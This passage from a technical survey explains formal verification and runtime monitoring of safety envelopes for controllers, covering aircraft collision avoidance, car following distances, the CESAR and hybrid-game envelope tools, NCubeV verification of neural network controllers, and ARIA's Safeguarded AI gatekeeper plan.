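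Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) reduce this problem in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* with a more permissive set of regions, which also accepts an advisory if a later one can still correct it. This helped them judge preventive advisories such as "do not climb" and revealed further unexpected behaviour. The guarantee still assumes that both aircraft's positions and speeds are known exactly, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder keeps its vertical speed.

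### The distance between two cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules for self-driving cars that researchers at Mobileye use as the basis for their own vehicles. A car that keeps a safe distance may accelerate or brake as it likes within its physical limits. Otherwise it must respond in a prescribed way. For example, a car following another must brake at least at a minimum rate. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, turned these rules into a hybrid program and proved that cars in the same lane don't collide, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other.

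For a car with speed v₁ behind one with speed v₂, the safe distance is

```
v₁·ε + A·ε²/2 + (v₁ + A·ε)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)
```

or zero if this is negative. Here ε is the reaction time, A is the maximum acceleration, b is the braking rate that the rear car guarantees, and B is the hardest braking of the front car. The first three terms are the distance from the earlier example of a car facing a wall. The last term is the distance that the front car covers even if it brakes as hard as it can. With the earlier values (20 metres per second, 0.5 seconds, A = 2 and b = 5), and B = 8 for a front car at the same speed, the safe distance is 54.35 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

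Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the rule would fail with any shorter distance. If the gap is any smaller, the model has a run in which the front car brakes fully, the rear car accelerates until its reaction time is over and then brakes at the minimum rate, and the two collide. They state this as a diamond formula.

The result gives the shortest distance beyond which a rule can allow *every* acceleration, but the envelope could still permit more. If the rear car coasts for the next half second, it needs 10 + 40 − 25 = 25 metres, but the rule already requires braking at that distance.

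They then derived a ModelPlex monitor from the model and ran it in a simulation with a faulty rear car. The monitor raised an alarm when the car accelerated for one step too many. Braking at that moment would have prevented the collision that followed. They left sideways motion to future work because their proofs for motion along the lane rely on a car stopping before it changes direction, and a car can change its sideways direction without stopping.

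### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

Writing the tests by hand is risky because a prover can accept a model whose controller is wrong. Suppose an engineer mistypes both tests in a car's controller model, so that neither acceleration nor braking is ever allowed. The safety proof then succeeds vacuously, but the monitor derived from this model would reject every action, including the fallback.

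The obstacle that moves out of the car's way, from Selvaraj and colleagues, is a less obvious case. In their numerical example, a car stands 1 metre from an obstacle, with a cycle of 1 second, a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and normal braking of 3. Its safety controller lets a requested acceleration through if

```
distance to obstacle  ≥  v·ε + A·ε²/2
```

This test is faulty because it only ensures that the car doesn't reach the obstacle within the next cycle, and ignores the distance needed to brake afterwards. At a standstill the right side is 1 metre, so the controller accepts a request for 1.8 metres per second squared. One second later the car is moving at 1.8 metres per second, is 0.1 metres from the obstacle, and needs 0.54 metres to stop.

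The model assumes that an obstacle never appears closer than the car's braking distance. This reasonable-looking assumption discards every run in which the obstacle stays where it is in the next cycle. The prover still accepts the model. The proof uses the loop invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle", which is true even when the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle.

To rule this out, Selvaraj and colleagues require a second proof alongside the usual one. With J for the loop invariant, env for the part of the program that places the obstacle, and y for its next position, the condition is

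```
J  ∧  y is a possible next position   →   ⟨env⟩ (obstacle is at y)
```

Whenever the invariant holds, the assumptions must allow every realistic move of the obstacle, including staying still. The weak invariant doesn't meet this condition at 0.1 metres. A stronger invariant, which requires enough room to brake, does meet it, but the faulty controller doesn't preserve that invariant, so the safety proof now fails, as it should. Adding the braking distance (v + A·ε)²/(2·3) to the controller's test repairs the model, and both proofs succeed.

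In their other example, the assumptions ensure safety without the controller. The model assumes that the car's ordinary driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in one cycle than its braking distance. Together with the assumption about obstacles, this prevents a collision within the cycle, so the proof succeeds whatever the safety controller does. Proving that the model has at least one safe run doesn't reveal the mistake, because the model has many. Selvaraj and colleagues instead remove the controller from the loop and require a proof that some run then breaks the invariant. If no run does, the safety proof is not evidence that the controller is correct.

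A runtime monitor doesn't make up for these errors. In the moving-obstacle example, a check of the model's assumptions fails only at 0.1 metres, after the dangerous acceleration and too late for the fallback to help. In the other example, the fallback may brake the car needlessly whenever the driving software breaks the excessive assumption.

The water tank contains a milder version of the problem. At x = 0, the envelope allows f = −1, so the controller monitor accepts a request to drain an empty tank. But the modelled plant, {x′ = −1 & x ≥ 0}, can run only for zero seconds, because the level would immediately become negative. That satisfies the monitor's theorem, but the safety proof covers none of the time until the next reading. The request is harmless in a real tank, but the model monitor raises an alarm at the next reading because the model has no run in which time passes. If the lower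 bound were a safety requirement and not a physical fact, for example to keep a pump from running dry, the same model would leave a real accident out of the safety proof.

Raising the lower limit for the flow from −1 to the larger of −1 and −x/ε removes the blockage, because the modelled tank can then always drain for a full cycle. Strauss and Mitsch had to avoid a similar blockage in their car model, where braking would give a stopped car a negative speed, which the model forbids. They added the option of zero acceleration for a stopped car so that time can pass.

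### Filling in the blanks

Engineers can usually list a machine's possible actions and write down its equations of motion. The hard part, according to Kabra and colleagues, is finding the exact condition under which each action is safe, and most first designs need correcting before a proof succeeds. Their tool CESAR computes these conditions. The user supplies a sketch of the model with blanks, here for a train that must stop before point e:

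```
assumptions ∧ □₀  →  [( (?□₁; a := A  ∪  ?□₂; a := −B); plant )∗] (p < e)
```

The blank □₀ stands for the loop invariant, and □₁ and □₂ stand for the tests that guard acceleration and braking. A solution must satisfy two conditions. The completed formula must be provable with that invariant, and at least one test must be true in every state where the invariant holds:

```
assumptions ∧ □₀  →  □₁ ∨ □₂
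```

The second condition rules out the car model with two impossible tests. It still allows a trivial solution in which □₀ is "false" and the train is never allowed to start, so CESAR also looks for the best solution. One solution is better than another if it has a larger set of starting states or, when the sets are equal, more permissive tests. A best solution always exists, since merging any two solutions produces one at least as good as both. The merged envelope allows an action in any state where at least one of the two originals covers the state and allows the action.

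Kabra and colleagues describe the best solution as a game between two players. One player chooses the train's actions and tries to keep it safe. The opponent decides how long each cycle lasts, up to ε, and how many cycles there are. They write the game in *differential game logic*, an extension of dL in which the sign ∩ marks a choice by the safe player:

```
best invariant I:         [((a := A ∩ a := −B); plant)∗] (p < e)
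best test for a := A:     [a := A; plant] I
```

The invariant holds in exactly the states from which a perfect player could keep the train safe forever. An action passes its test if the train is still in such a state no matter when the opponent ends the cycle. This is the same idea as the winning region of a shield, but here the states are continuous and A, B and ε remain symbols.

A running machine can't solve a game in every cycle, so CESAR has to turn both formulas into plain arithmetic, and the loop stands in the way. CESAR therefore first restricts the safe player to choosing one action and keeping it forever. This restriction can only shrink the set of winning states, so the result remains safe. Choosing full braking again in every cycle has the same effect as braking once without interruption, so the loop disappears. The prover then solves the equations of motion for a braking train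 and obtains the familiar invariant and test:

```
I:              e − p  >  v²/(2B)
test for A:     e − p  >  v·ε + A·ε²/2 + (v + A·ε)²/(2B)
test for −B:    true
```

This envelope is the best possible only for the two actions in the sketch. If the engineer added coasting as a third, CESAR could compute a separate, less demanding test for it.

### A corridor with a corner

Keeping a single action forever isn't always the best strategy. In another of Kabra and colleagues' examples, a robot moves left along a horizontal corridor and must turn down into a side passage before it reaches a dead end. It can only move left or down, always at speed V. Both passages are 2R wide, and the corner is centred at (0, 0), with y increasing downwards.

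If the robot may choose only one direction forever, it is safe only when it is already in line with the side passage, where |x| < R. In the horizontal corridor, moving left forever ends at the dead end and moving down forever ends at the wall. CESAR then lets the safe player change direction once. The robot can now drive left and turn down at the corner, provided it gets a chance to decide while it is passing the opening. It travels at most V·ε between decisions, so it can't miss an opening of width 2R if V·ε < 2R. In that case, the computed tests are:

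```
left:    x > −R + V·ε
down:    y < R − V·ε   ∨   x < R
```

With R = 1 metre, a speed of 1 metre per second and a cycle of 0.5 seconds, the robot may move left as long as x > −0.5, and down if y < 0.5 or x < 1.

| Position | Left | Down | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 0 | allowed | allowed | There is room for half a metre in either direction. |
| x = 3, y = 0.7 | allowed | refused | Moving down could hit the wall. |
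| x = 0, y = 0 | allowed | allowed | The robot can turn now or in the next cycle. |
| x = −0.7, y = 0 | refused | allowed | Moving left could carry the robot past the opening. |

With a cycle of 2.5 seconds, the robot could pass the whole opening between two decisions. CESAR then excludes the horizontal corridor outside the corner from the invariant, because no controller could guarantee that the robot makes the turn.

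Allowing a second change of direction adds no further states. Kabra and colleagues prove that once an extra change adds nothing, no larger finite number of changes will, so CESAR can stop. Showing that the solution is the best possible also requires proving that the opponent can force an accident from every remaining state. For the train, they compare two copies of the model, one that always brakes and one that may do anything. The braking train always has at least as much room as the other, so if braking can't prevent an accident, no other action can. For the corridor, a similar argument shows that the dead end is a trap, because the robot can't move right.

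### What CESAR computed

Kabra and colleagues tested CESAR on eight problems and had KeYmaera X check every result. All eight envelopes passed.

| Problem | Task | Time to compute | Time to check | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Stop before a given point | 14 s | 9 s | yes |
| Sled | Swerve left or right around a wall | 20 s | 8 s | yes |
| Intersection | Cross before the light turns red, or stop in time | 49 s | 44 s | yes |
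| Parachute | Keep the falling speed below a limit | 46 s | 8 s | no |
| Curvebot | Steer around an obstacle | 26 s | 9 s | no |
| Coolant | Absorb enough heat without discharging too much water | 49 s | 20 s | yes |
| Corridor | Turn the corner | 20 s | 8 s | yes |
| Power station | Produce energy and deliver a quota in time | 26 s | 17 s | yes |

The computation was automatic, but the researchers tested for optimality by hand. The coolant, corridor and power station problems need strategies that switch between actions. The power station, for example, may have to store energy, deliver its quota and then go back to storing.

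The two envelopes that don't permit as much as possible belong to systems whose equations have no solution in plain arithmetic. For these, CESAR relies on a separate tool to find conditions that the motion preserves, and the result can be too strict. In the parachute problem, suppose the speed limit is 10 metres per second and a person with an open parachute eventually falls at 5. Opening the parachute at 7 metres per second is safe, because the fall only slows down. But the computed envelope allows opening only at 5 metres per second or less.

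Quantifier elimination limits how large a problem CESAR can handle. Simplifying formulas between steps helps a great deal, reducing the time for one benchmark from more than 20 minutes to 26 seconds.

CESAR's second condition also has a gap. It guarantees that some test is true, but not that the plant's differential equation can run for more than zero seconds after the action. A stopped train that brakes again has this problem, as the empty tank did. It is harmless for the train, which stays where it is, but an engineer has to check it for each new model.

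### When the surroundings make choices too

CESAR's template has one loop, a finite list of actions and a plant that can vary only in how long each cycle lasts. It does not cover the many safety problems that involve another agent making its own decisions. The first ACAS X models had a similar limit because they let only one aircraft manoeuvre. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) therefore models an encounter as a *hybrid game*, in which the two pilots decide independently, and again identifies safe regions for the advisories.

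In 2025 Kabra and colleagues developed a method that computes envelopes for hybrid games in general. In these games, either player may choose values, branches, durations and numbers of repetitions at any point in the program. The goal can be to avoid an accident, reach a target, or both.

Their method assigns a formula to each part of the program. The formula describes states from which the controller can still win the rest of the game, and the envelope allows a choice only if it leads to a part whose formula is true. They call this assignment a *subvalue map*. In one small game, the controller must keep a position x positive. In each round it either raises the speed v by a fixed amount a, as often as it likes, or lowers v by 1 and picks a new a. The opponent then lets x move at speed v for any length of time. The computed conditions are:

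```
raise v:    x > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ a > 0)
lower v:    x > 0 ∧ v ≥ 1
```

At x = 2 and v = 1.5, the controller may either raise or lower the speed. At v = 0.5, it must not lower the speed, because x would then move towards zero for as long as the opponent chose. At v = −1 with a = 0.4, it must raise the speed at least three times before it lets x move. At v = −1 with a = 0, it cannot win.

The controller can still get stuck even if every formula is correct. If the map in this example never allowed the option "raise v", each formula would still describe only winning states, but the controller would have no permitted choice at v = 0.5. Kabra and colleagues therefore add conditions that link the formulas. If the formula for a point where the controller has a choice is true, the formula for at least one option must also be true. If the controller decides how often to repeat a loop, the envelope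 must also always contain a way to leave it, so that the controller can't be forced to repeat the loop forever.

They prove that every hybrid game has a most permissive map. But its formulas may contain games, and no algorithm can decide all such formulas. The tool therefore looks only for formulas in plain arithmetic, which a running machine can evaluate quickly. It works backwards from the goal, guesses a formula for each loop, and then verifies the guess. It can also compute a map for the opponent. If the two maps together cover every state, the controller's map is the best possible.

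To use the map as a monitor, Kabra and colleagues transfer all the controller's choices to its opponent, subject to the map's tests. This represents an untrusted controller that behaves as badly as the monitor allows. They prove that the controller still wins the game from every state that satisfies the map's formula for the whole game.

The tool solved five new problems that were beyond both CESAR and NYCS, an existing tool for hybrid games:

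| Problem | What makes it difficult | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train that reacts to events | The controller decides when to act, not a clock | 23 s |
| Endless track | The vehicle must change direction infinitely often | 233 s |
| Surgical robot | The surgeon's force is arbitrary, and the damping can take any value from zero up | 168 s |
| Highway driving | The car ahead may brake suddenly | 91 s |
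| Robot with a target | It must reach a place and avoid danger on the way | 21 s |

CESAR fails on the endless track because it searches only strategies with a finite number of changes. The train model requires at least one unit of time to pass in each round. Otherwise, a controller that may act at any time could "win" by interrupting the motion infinitely often, so that the train never gets near the danger.

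The new tool took about as long as CESAR on CESAR's eight problems. It did worse than NYCS on 25 randomly generated problems with fixed numbers, in which a small drone must reach a safe zone between obstacles. The drone always flies forward and can choose only between up and down, changing at most once per second. NYCS solved all 25, the new tool solved 17 and ran out of time on the other 8, and CESAR solved none because the problems don't fit its template. But NYCS can't leave quantities such as braking power as symbols, so it must redo the computation for each new value. Kabra and colleagues suggest combining the two by having NYCS propose the formulas for loops and their tool verify them.

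## 2024 to 2026: neural network controllers, monitored or proved safe in advance

A monitor rejects a neural network's unsafe decisions one at a time at runtime. If the network is small enough, engineers can use the monitor's formula to search for unsafe decisions before the machine runs. If the search proves that there are none, the machine needs no runtime check of its actions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer describe this method, called VerSAILLE, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*.

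### The monitor as a specification

A network that has finished learning gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so it is a function g from states to actions. With J for the loop invariant and CM for the controller monitor, VerSAILLE requires that for every state x

```
J(x)  →  CM(x, g(x))
```

Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with their toy car, whose position p must stay positive and whose controller sets the velocity directly. Its network must satisfy

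```
p > 0  →  p + ε·v⁺ > 0
```

Suppose ε is 0.5 seconds. A network that computes v⁺ = 1 − p passes, because p + 0.5·(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p is positive for every positive p. A network that computes v⁺ = 1 − 3p fails, because at p = 2 it outputs a velocity of −5, which takes the car to −0.5 by the next decision.

Neither calculation involves a differential equation or a sequence of decisions, because the dL proof already covers the motion. Tools that analyse the network and the plant together must follow both step by step, and their guarantees hold only for a limited time.

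To connect the network to the dL proof, Teuber and colleagues translate it into a hybrid program, its *nondeterministic mirror*:

```
mirror:   u⁺ := ∗;  ?(u⁺ = g(x));  u := u⁺
```

This program picks an arbitrary action u⁺ and discards the run unless the network would have chosen that action. The safety proof is an induction over control cycles. If the invariant holds at the start of a cycle, the specification ensures that the network's action passes the controller monitor, and the monitor's theorem then ensures that the invariant holds at the end. The envelope's guarantee therefore applies to the network for a run of any length.

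Engineers can restrict the proof to the range of speeds and distances on which they trained the network. This adds a test to the plant that discards every run that leaves the range, so the theorem does not cover those runs. The theorem also treats g as a function of exact real numbers and does not account for rounding.

### Why ordinary network verifiers are not enough

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, which may multiply a variable by a constant but not by itself or another variable. The braking distance v²/(2B) is not linear because it multiplies the speed by itself. The verifiers also require a fixed layout, with one list of conditions on the inputs followed by alternatives for the outputs, while a monitor can nest "and" and "or" in any order. Rewriting one of the aircraft formulas in this layout could produce up to 39 trillion cases.

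Teuber and colleagues built NCubeV, a tool that prepares such a formula for an existing linear verifier and then checks the verifier's answers. NCubeV first encloses each curved condition between straight lines. Suppose a decision is unsafe only if v² > 20, and v lies between 0 and 10. In this range v² is at most 10v, so every unsafe decision also satisfies 10v > 20, or v > 2. Searching for decisions with v > 2 therefore can't miss an unsafe one, though it may produce false alarms.

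NCubeV then divides the possible inputs into non-overlapping pieces and writes one query for each piece, listing all the unsafe outputs for that piece. This keeps the linear verifier from analysing the same inputs repeatedly. The formula with 39 trillion possible cases produces about 19,000 queries.

The last step removes the false alarms. NCubeV supports networks of *ReLU* neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs or zero, whichever is larger. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the whole network is a single linear formula. The verifier reports possible violations as regions where no neuron switches, so an arithmetic solver can check the exact, curved condition there without considering each neuron. In the example, if the verifier reports a region between v = 3 and v = 4, NCubeV discards it because v² is at most 16 there.

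Teuber and colleagues prove that the algorithm reports a network as unsafe exactly when an unsafe decision exists in the range it examines, but in the worst case its running time doubles with each additional neuron.

### Cruise control, aircraft and an airship

In the cruise control test, a car follows another that drives at a constant speed. Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 64 neurons, and NCubeV found that about 3 percent of the network's inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which ended in crashes. They then trained it further, starting about 13 percent of the runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the network made unsafe decisions only at distances of up to 0.08, on a scale that runs to 100. NCubeV took about two minutes to prove it safe everywhere else. An emergency brake can cover the remaining region, so this car would need a runtime check only when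 it was almost touching the one ahead.

For comparison, they gave four established tools that analyse the network and plant together 0.009 percent of the same states. Only one tool proved anything, and it took almost 12 minutes to prove that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds. Six general-purpose arithmetic solvers were given the whole problem, and each ran out of time, ran out of memory or returned no answer.

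The aircraft test used networks that other researchers had trained to issue the vertical advisories of ACAS X. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advisory determines which network is used. For the envelope, the test used the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had derived by hand. Teuber and colleagues considered only intruders in level flight, between 6 and 40 seconds before a possible near collision.

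Two of the eight networks, those that follow "do not climb" and "do not descend", were each proved safe within about 20 minutes. For "do not climb", the straight-line approximation alone would have left false alarms, so the proof needed the exact check. The other six networks were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions each. In one case, the pilot is following advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more when the network advises a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. A partial search with climbing or descending intruders also found unsafe advisories for the two networks proved safe.

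In a third test, an airship had to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, its network flew it for 30,000 steps without a crash. NCubeV still found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occur when a simulator draws gusts at random.

### A car on a single-lane highway

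Prebet and colleagues applied runtime protection and advance proof to the same car. The task came from a case study for the ABZ 2025 conference, which supplied a written specification, trained networks and a driving simulator, highway-env. In the cruise control test the front car never changed its speed. Here it may brake or accelerate at any moment:

```
( other;  (own ∪ ?(t < tlast + ε));  limit;  motion )∗
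```

The program `other` gives the other car any acceleration between −B and A. `own` chooses the controlled car's acceleration and stores the time in `tlast`. A round may skip `own` if less than ε seconds have passed since `own` last ran, so the other car can react several times before the controlled car does. `limit` sets a car's acceleration to zero when the car has stopped or reached top speed, and `motion` contains the differential equations.

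The controlled car's brakes may be weaker on some occasions than on others, but they always achieve at least b. Let d be the gap between the cars, v₁ the speed of the controlled car and v₂ the speed of the car ahead. An acceleration a is allowed if d is not negative and the condition for its case is true:

```
brakes at b or harder:     v₁²/(2b)  <  d + v₂²/(2B)
stops within the cycle:    v₁²/(2|a|)  <  d + v₂²/(2B)
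otherwise:                 v₁·ε + a·ε²/2 + (v₁ + a·ε)²/(2b)  <  d + v₂²/(2B)
```

The left side is the distance the controlled car needs to stop, and the right side is the distance available if the front car brakes as hard as it can. The first case uses b even when the controlled car is braking harder, because nothing guarantees it can keep braking that hard. The third case tests the acceleration the controller has chosen, so it permits coasting at distances where the rule Strauss and Mitsch verified already requires braking.

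A second proof covers a controlled car with another car behind it, where the fallback is to accelerate. It describes the road from the viewpoint of an observer moving at top speed, to whom an accelerating car appears to be braking. KeYmaera X completed each safety proof in less than 17 seconds.

The network has three outputs, one each for braking, keeping the speed and accelerating, and the largest output determines the action. Prebet and colleagues wrote a second controller model with these three outputs and proved that every run of it is also a run of the first, which carries the safety proof over. ModelPlex then supplied the monitor. They used a cycle of 1 second and a maximum of 5 metres per second squared for both acceleration and braking. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the gap must exceed these values:

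| Action | Brakes guarantee 5 m/s² | Brakes guarantee 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 m | 26.7 m |
| Keep the speed | 20 m | 46.7 m |
| Accelerate | 45 m | 86.7 m |

A network that has learned to rely on full braking power will therefore follow far too closely if its brakes are weaker.

### The same network with and without protection

The networks supplied with the case study could not be used here because their actions differed from those in the written specification. Each action raised or lowered a target speed instead of setting an acceleration, and a separate controller brought the car to that speed. If a car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" would lower the target to 15, and the car would still speed up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network that sets the acceleration directly.

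In 1,000 test runs, the front car made an emergency stop and the controlled car could brake at only 3 metres per second squared. On its own, the network crashed in 99.6 percent of the runs and earned a mean reward of 5.44. With a VeriPhy-style sandbox, which replaces refused actions with braking, it never crashed and earned a mean reward of 16.47. With justified speculative control, which carries out the allowed action that the network ranks highest, it also never crashed and earned the same mean reward as with the sandbox.

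Justified speculative control kept the speed constant in 6.3 percent of time steps, while the car in the sandbox never did. With only three possible actions, taking the network's second choice instead of braking evidently made little difference to the reward.

These results are strong evidence that the monitor's condition is the right one, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The monitor was a Python program without VeriPhy's verified compilation. The simulated cars also deviated from the model so often that a full model monitor would have failed in most states. Justified speculative control lifts its restrictions when that happens, so it would have left the network unrestricted most of the time. Prebet and colleagues replaced the model monitor with a check that the current state satisfies the invariant. They also had to widen the speed limits in this check because the simulator occasionally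 produced speeds below zero or above the maximum.

All runs began in states that satisfied the invariant, where braking could still prevent a crash. To find enough such states, Prebet and colleagues reduced the number of cars on the road. The zero crash rate therefore doesn't apply to a car that starts too close to another for any controller to prevent a crash.

### A network that passed every test

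The unprotected network had driven flawlessly in the simulator's default setting. NCubeV analysed it in 3.6 hours and found almost 15,000 regions with unsafe decisions. When Prebet and colleagues used these regions to choose starting states, the network caused 538 crashes in the default setting, all of which braking would have prevented. They found 3,593 crashes when the front car made an emergency stop.

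They trace the failure to the training. The simulator's other cars follow a model developed to explain traffic jams, and they rarely brake hard in front of the controlled car. The simulated brakes always work at full power, although the specification allows weaker ones. The default starting positions also appear to cover only a small part of those the specification permits.

Prebet and colleagues trained a second network differently. In at least 80 percent of the runs, the starting state satisfied the invariant, and in each control cycle a car had a 15 percent chance of beginning an emergency stop. They also made the task easier by guaranteeing full braking power, and reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons to speed up verification. This network drove behind a braking car 1,000 times without crashing.

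NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations that started in them produced 4,852 crashes in the default setting and 8,713 when the front car braked. These results do not show that the second network was worse than the first, because the second analysis included up to five cars and assumed different brakes, and a count of regions does not measure their size or how often a car would enter them.

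A thousand successful runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because a network that crashes in 0.3 percent of runs still has about a 5 percent chance of completing all 1,000 without a crash. That figure also applies only to starting states and traffic drawn the same way as in the test. The verifier searches every state that satisfies the conditions, however rarely a simulator would produce it. Even when the proof fails, the search shows engineers where to start the next training runs.

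### Crashes that exist only in the simulator

Some simulated crashes seemed to contradict the safety proof, which rules out a crash when the controlled car brakes fully from the start. Such crashes occurred in 181 cases in the default setting and 40 with a braking front car.

The cause was the simulator's arithmetic. The simulator advances the cars in short time steps and simplifies their motion within each step. Suppose a program moves a car through each step at the speed it had when the step began. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second should stop after 40 metres. With 10 steps per second, the program makes it travel 41 metres, and with 100, it travels 40.1 metres. If an obstacle is 40.5 metres away, the car hits it in the first simulation but not in the second.

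Prebet and colleagues call such events *Euler crashes*, after the calculation method. With finer time steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but almost all the crashes the network caused remained. Most of the network's errors were therefore real, but a developer who trusted the coarse simulation would have blamed the brakes for some of the other crashes.

Prebet and colleagues use the term *model-to-simulation gap* for the wider problem that the system in the proof may differ from the one in the training simulator. This gap can arise before any real car is involved, unlike the known problem that a network trained in a simulator may perform worse in the real world. In this case, they treated the model as correct and the simulator as faulty because the written specification supported the model. They concede that this choice will not always be justified and that a specification may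 not always be available. Without one, engineers can tell from a discrepancy only that the model or the simulator is wrong, and they have to take measurements on a real car to find out which.

### Checking at runtime or proving in advance

A runtime check takes very little computation, whatever the size of the network. NCubeV, which analyzes a network in advance over all its inputs, took almost two hours for one with 32 neurons. The largest networks in the 2024 study had 270 neurons, and Teuber and colleagues know of no comparable analysis that covers all inputs of a much larger network. After retraining a network, engineers can reuse the monitor's formula, but they have to repeat the NCubeV analysis.

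Proving the network safe in advance is better than monitoring it when there is no obvious fallback action, or when the actions form a continuous range and a program can't check them all. Once the proof is done, the machine runs with the network alone. The envelope must still be well designed, because if it allows no action in some state that satisfies the invariant, no network can meet the specification there.

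A failed proof gives engineers a complete list of the network's faults before anyone uses the machine, while a monitor reveals a fault only when it is about to occur. But a monitored network has a guarantee from the start, and a network that fails its proof has none until the engineers have removed or guarded against every fault on the list.

The cruise control network suggests that engineers can sensibly use the verifier to find faults, retrain the network, and leave the few remaining regions to a monitor. If a network is too large to analyse, only the runtime check is available. In both cases, someone first has to prove an envelope safe. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a neural network that controls drug doses, constructs its invariant directly from the equations for the drug's course through the body instead of starting from an existing dL proof.

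### Controllers built on foundation models

*Foundation models* are large networks, trained on very broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks. One kind, the *vision-language-action model*, receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. NCubeV is far from able to verify such networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes placing systems that contain them inside a Simplex architecture, with a runtime monitor and a simple, verified backup controller that might brake a car or make a drone hover.

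The water tank's monitor needs only one number from a sensor, but a household robot's monitor needs a description of which objects are nearby, where they are and what they may do next. Zheng and colleagues want neural networks to translate camera images into an explicit description that the monitor can test. If the network overlooks a person, the description will be wrong and the monitor may approve a dangerous movement. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose that the networks also report how uncertain they are, and output "unknown" where necessary. Tests would help set the thresholds for intervention, but the paper stresses that thresholds chosen this way are not formal guarantees. It is a research agenda, and it lists verified planners that use foundation models as an open problem.

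Researchers have already built simpler filters for such robots. In *VLSA* (2025), a vision-language model identifies objects that may obstruct the robot, and depth measurements help locate them. A control barrier function then corrects the robot's movements to avoid them. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions a similar filter by Brunke and colleagues, which enforces rules that depend on what the objects are.

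The filter in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) ran on a real robot. Vision-language-action models often plan several movements at once, so the filter corrects them together, changing them as little as possible. In one demonstration, the arm went around a bottle in its way and completed its task. The filter treats the safety distance as a soft constraint, with an extra variable that allows a violation when the filter can't find a movement that keeps the full distance. In that situation, a ModelPlex sandbox would carry out its fallback action.

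These filters show that correcting a foundation model's actions is practical, but they lack a verified model. Neither *VLSA* nor *LIBERO-Safety* takes its condition from a hybrid program with a safety proof, and the condition in *VLSA* also depends on another network to determine which objects matter.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to supply such models on a much larger scale. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for its programme of that name, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would keep an autonomous AI system within agreed limits. Advanced AI would help experts write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a safety specification, and human teams would audit both. AI would also search for proofs, which a small, verified program would check. A proof might put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather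 than rule out every accident. Possible applications included balancing an electricity grid and controlling medical devices.

The plan contains the main parts of ModelPlex's scheme. If verification of the high-performance controller fails, the system switches to a backup with stronger guarantees. Dalrymple considers runtime verification particularly useful when an advance proof would have to cover exponentially many cases. It would also be useful for networks already proved safe, because a monitor can detect that the real surroundings no longer match the model, which an advance proof alone can't do.

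In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's plan, that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to train AI models and moved its £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Cybersecurity is now the first area of application. Physical systems remain a later goal, for which Ammann still describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, certified as a single system.

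The funding call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Such software is precisely defined, so a proof can refer to it directly. A gatekeeper for an electricity grid would first need a grid model that engineers trust, and making such models possible is one of the programme's research goals.
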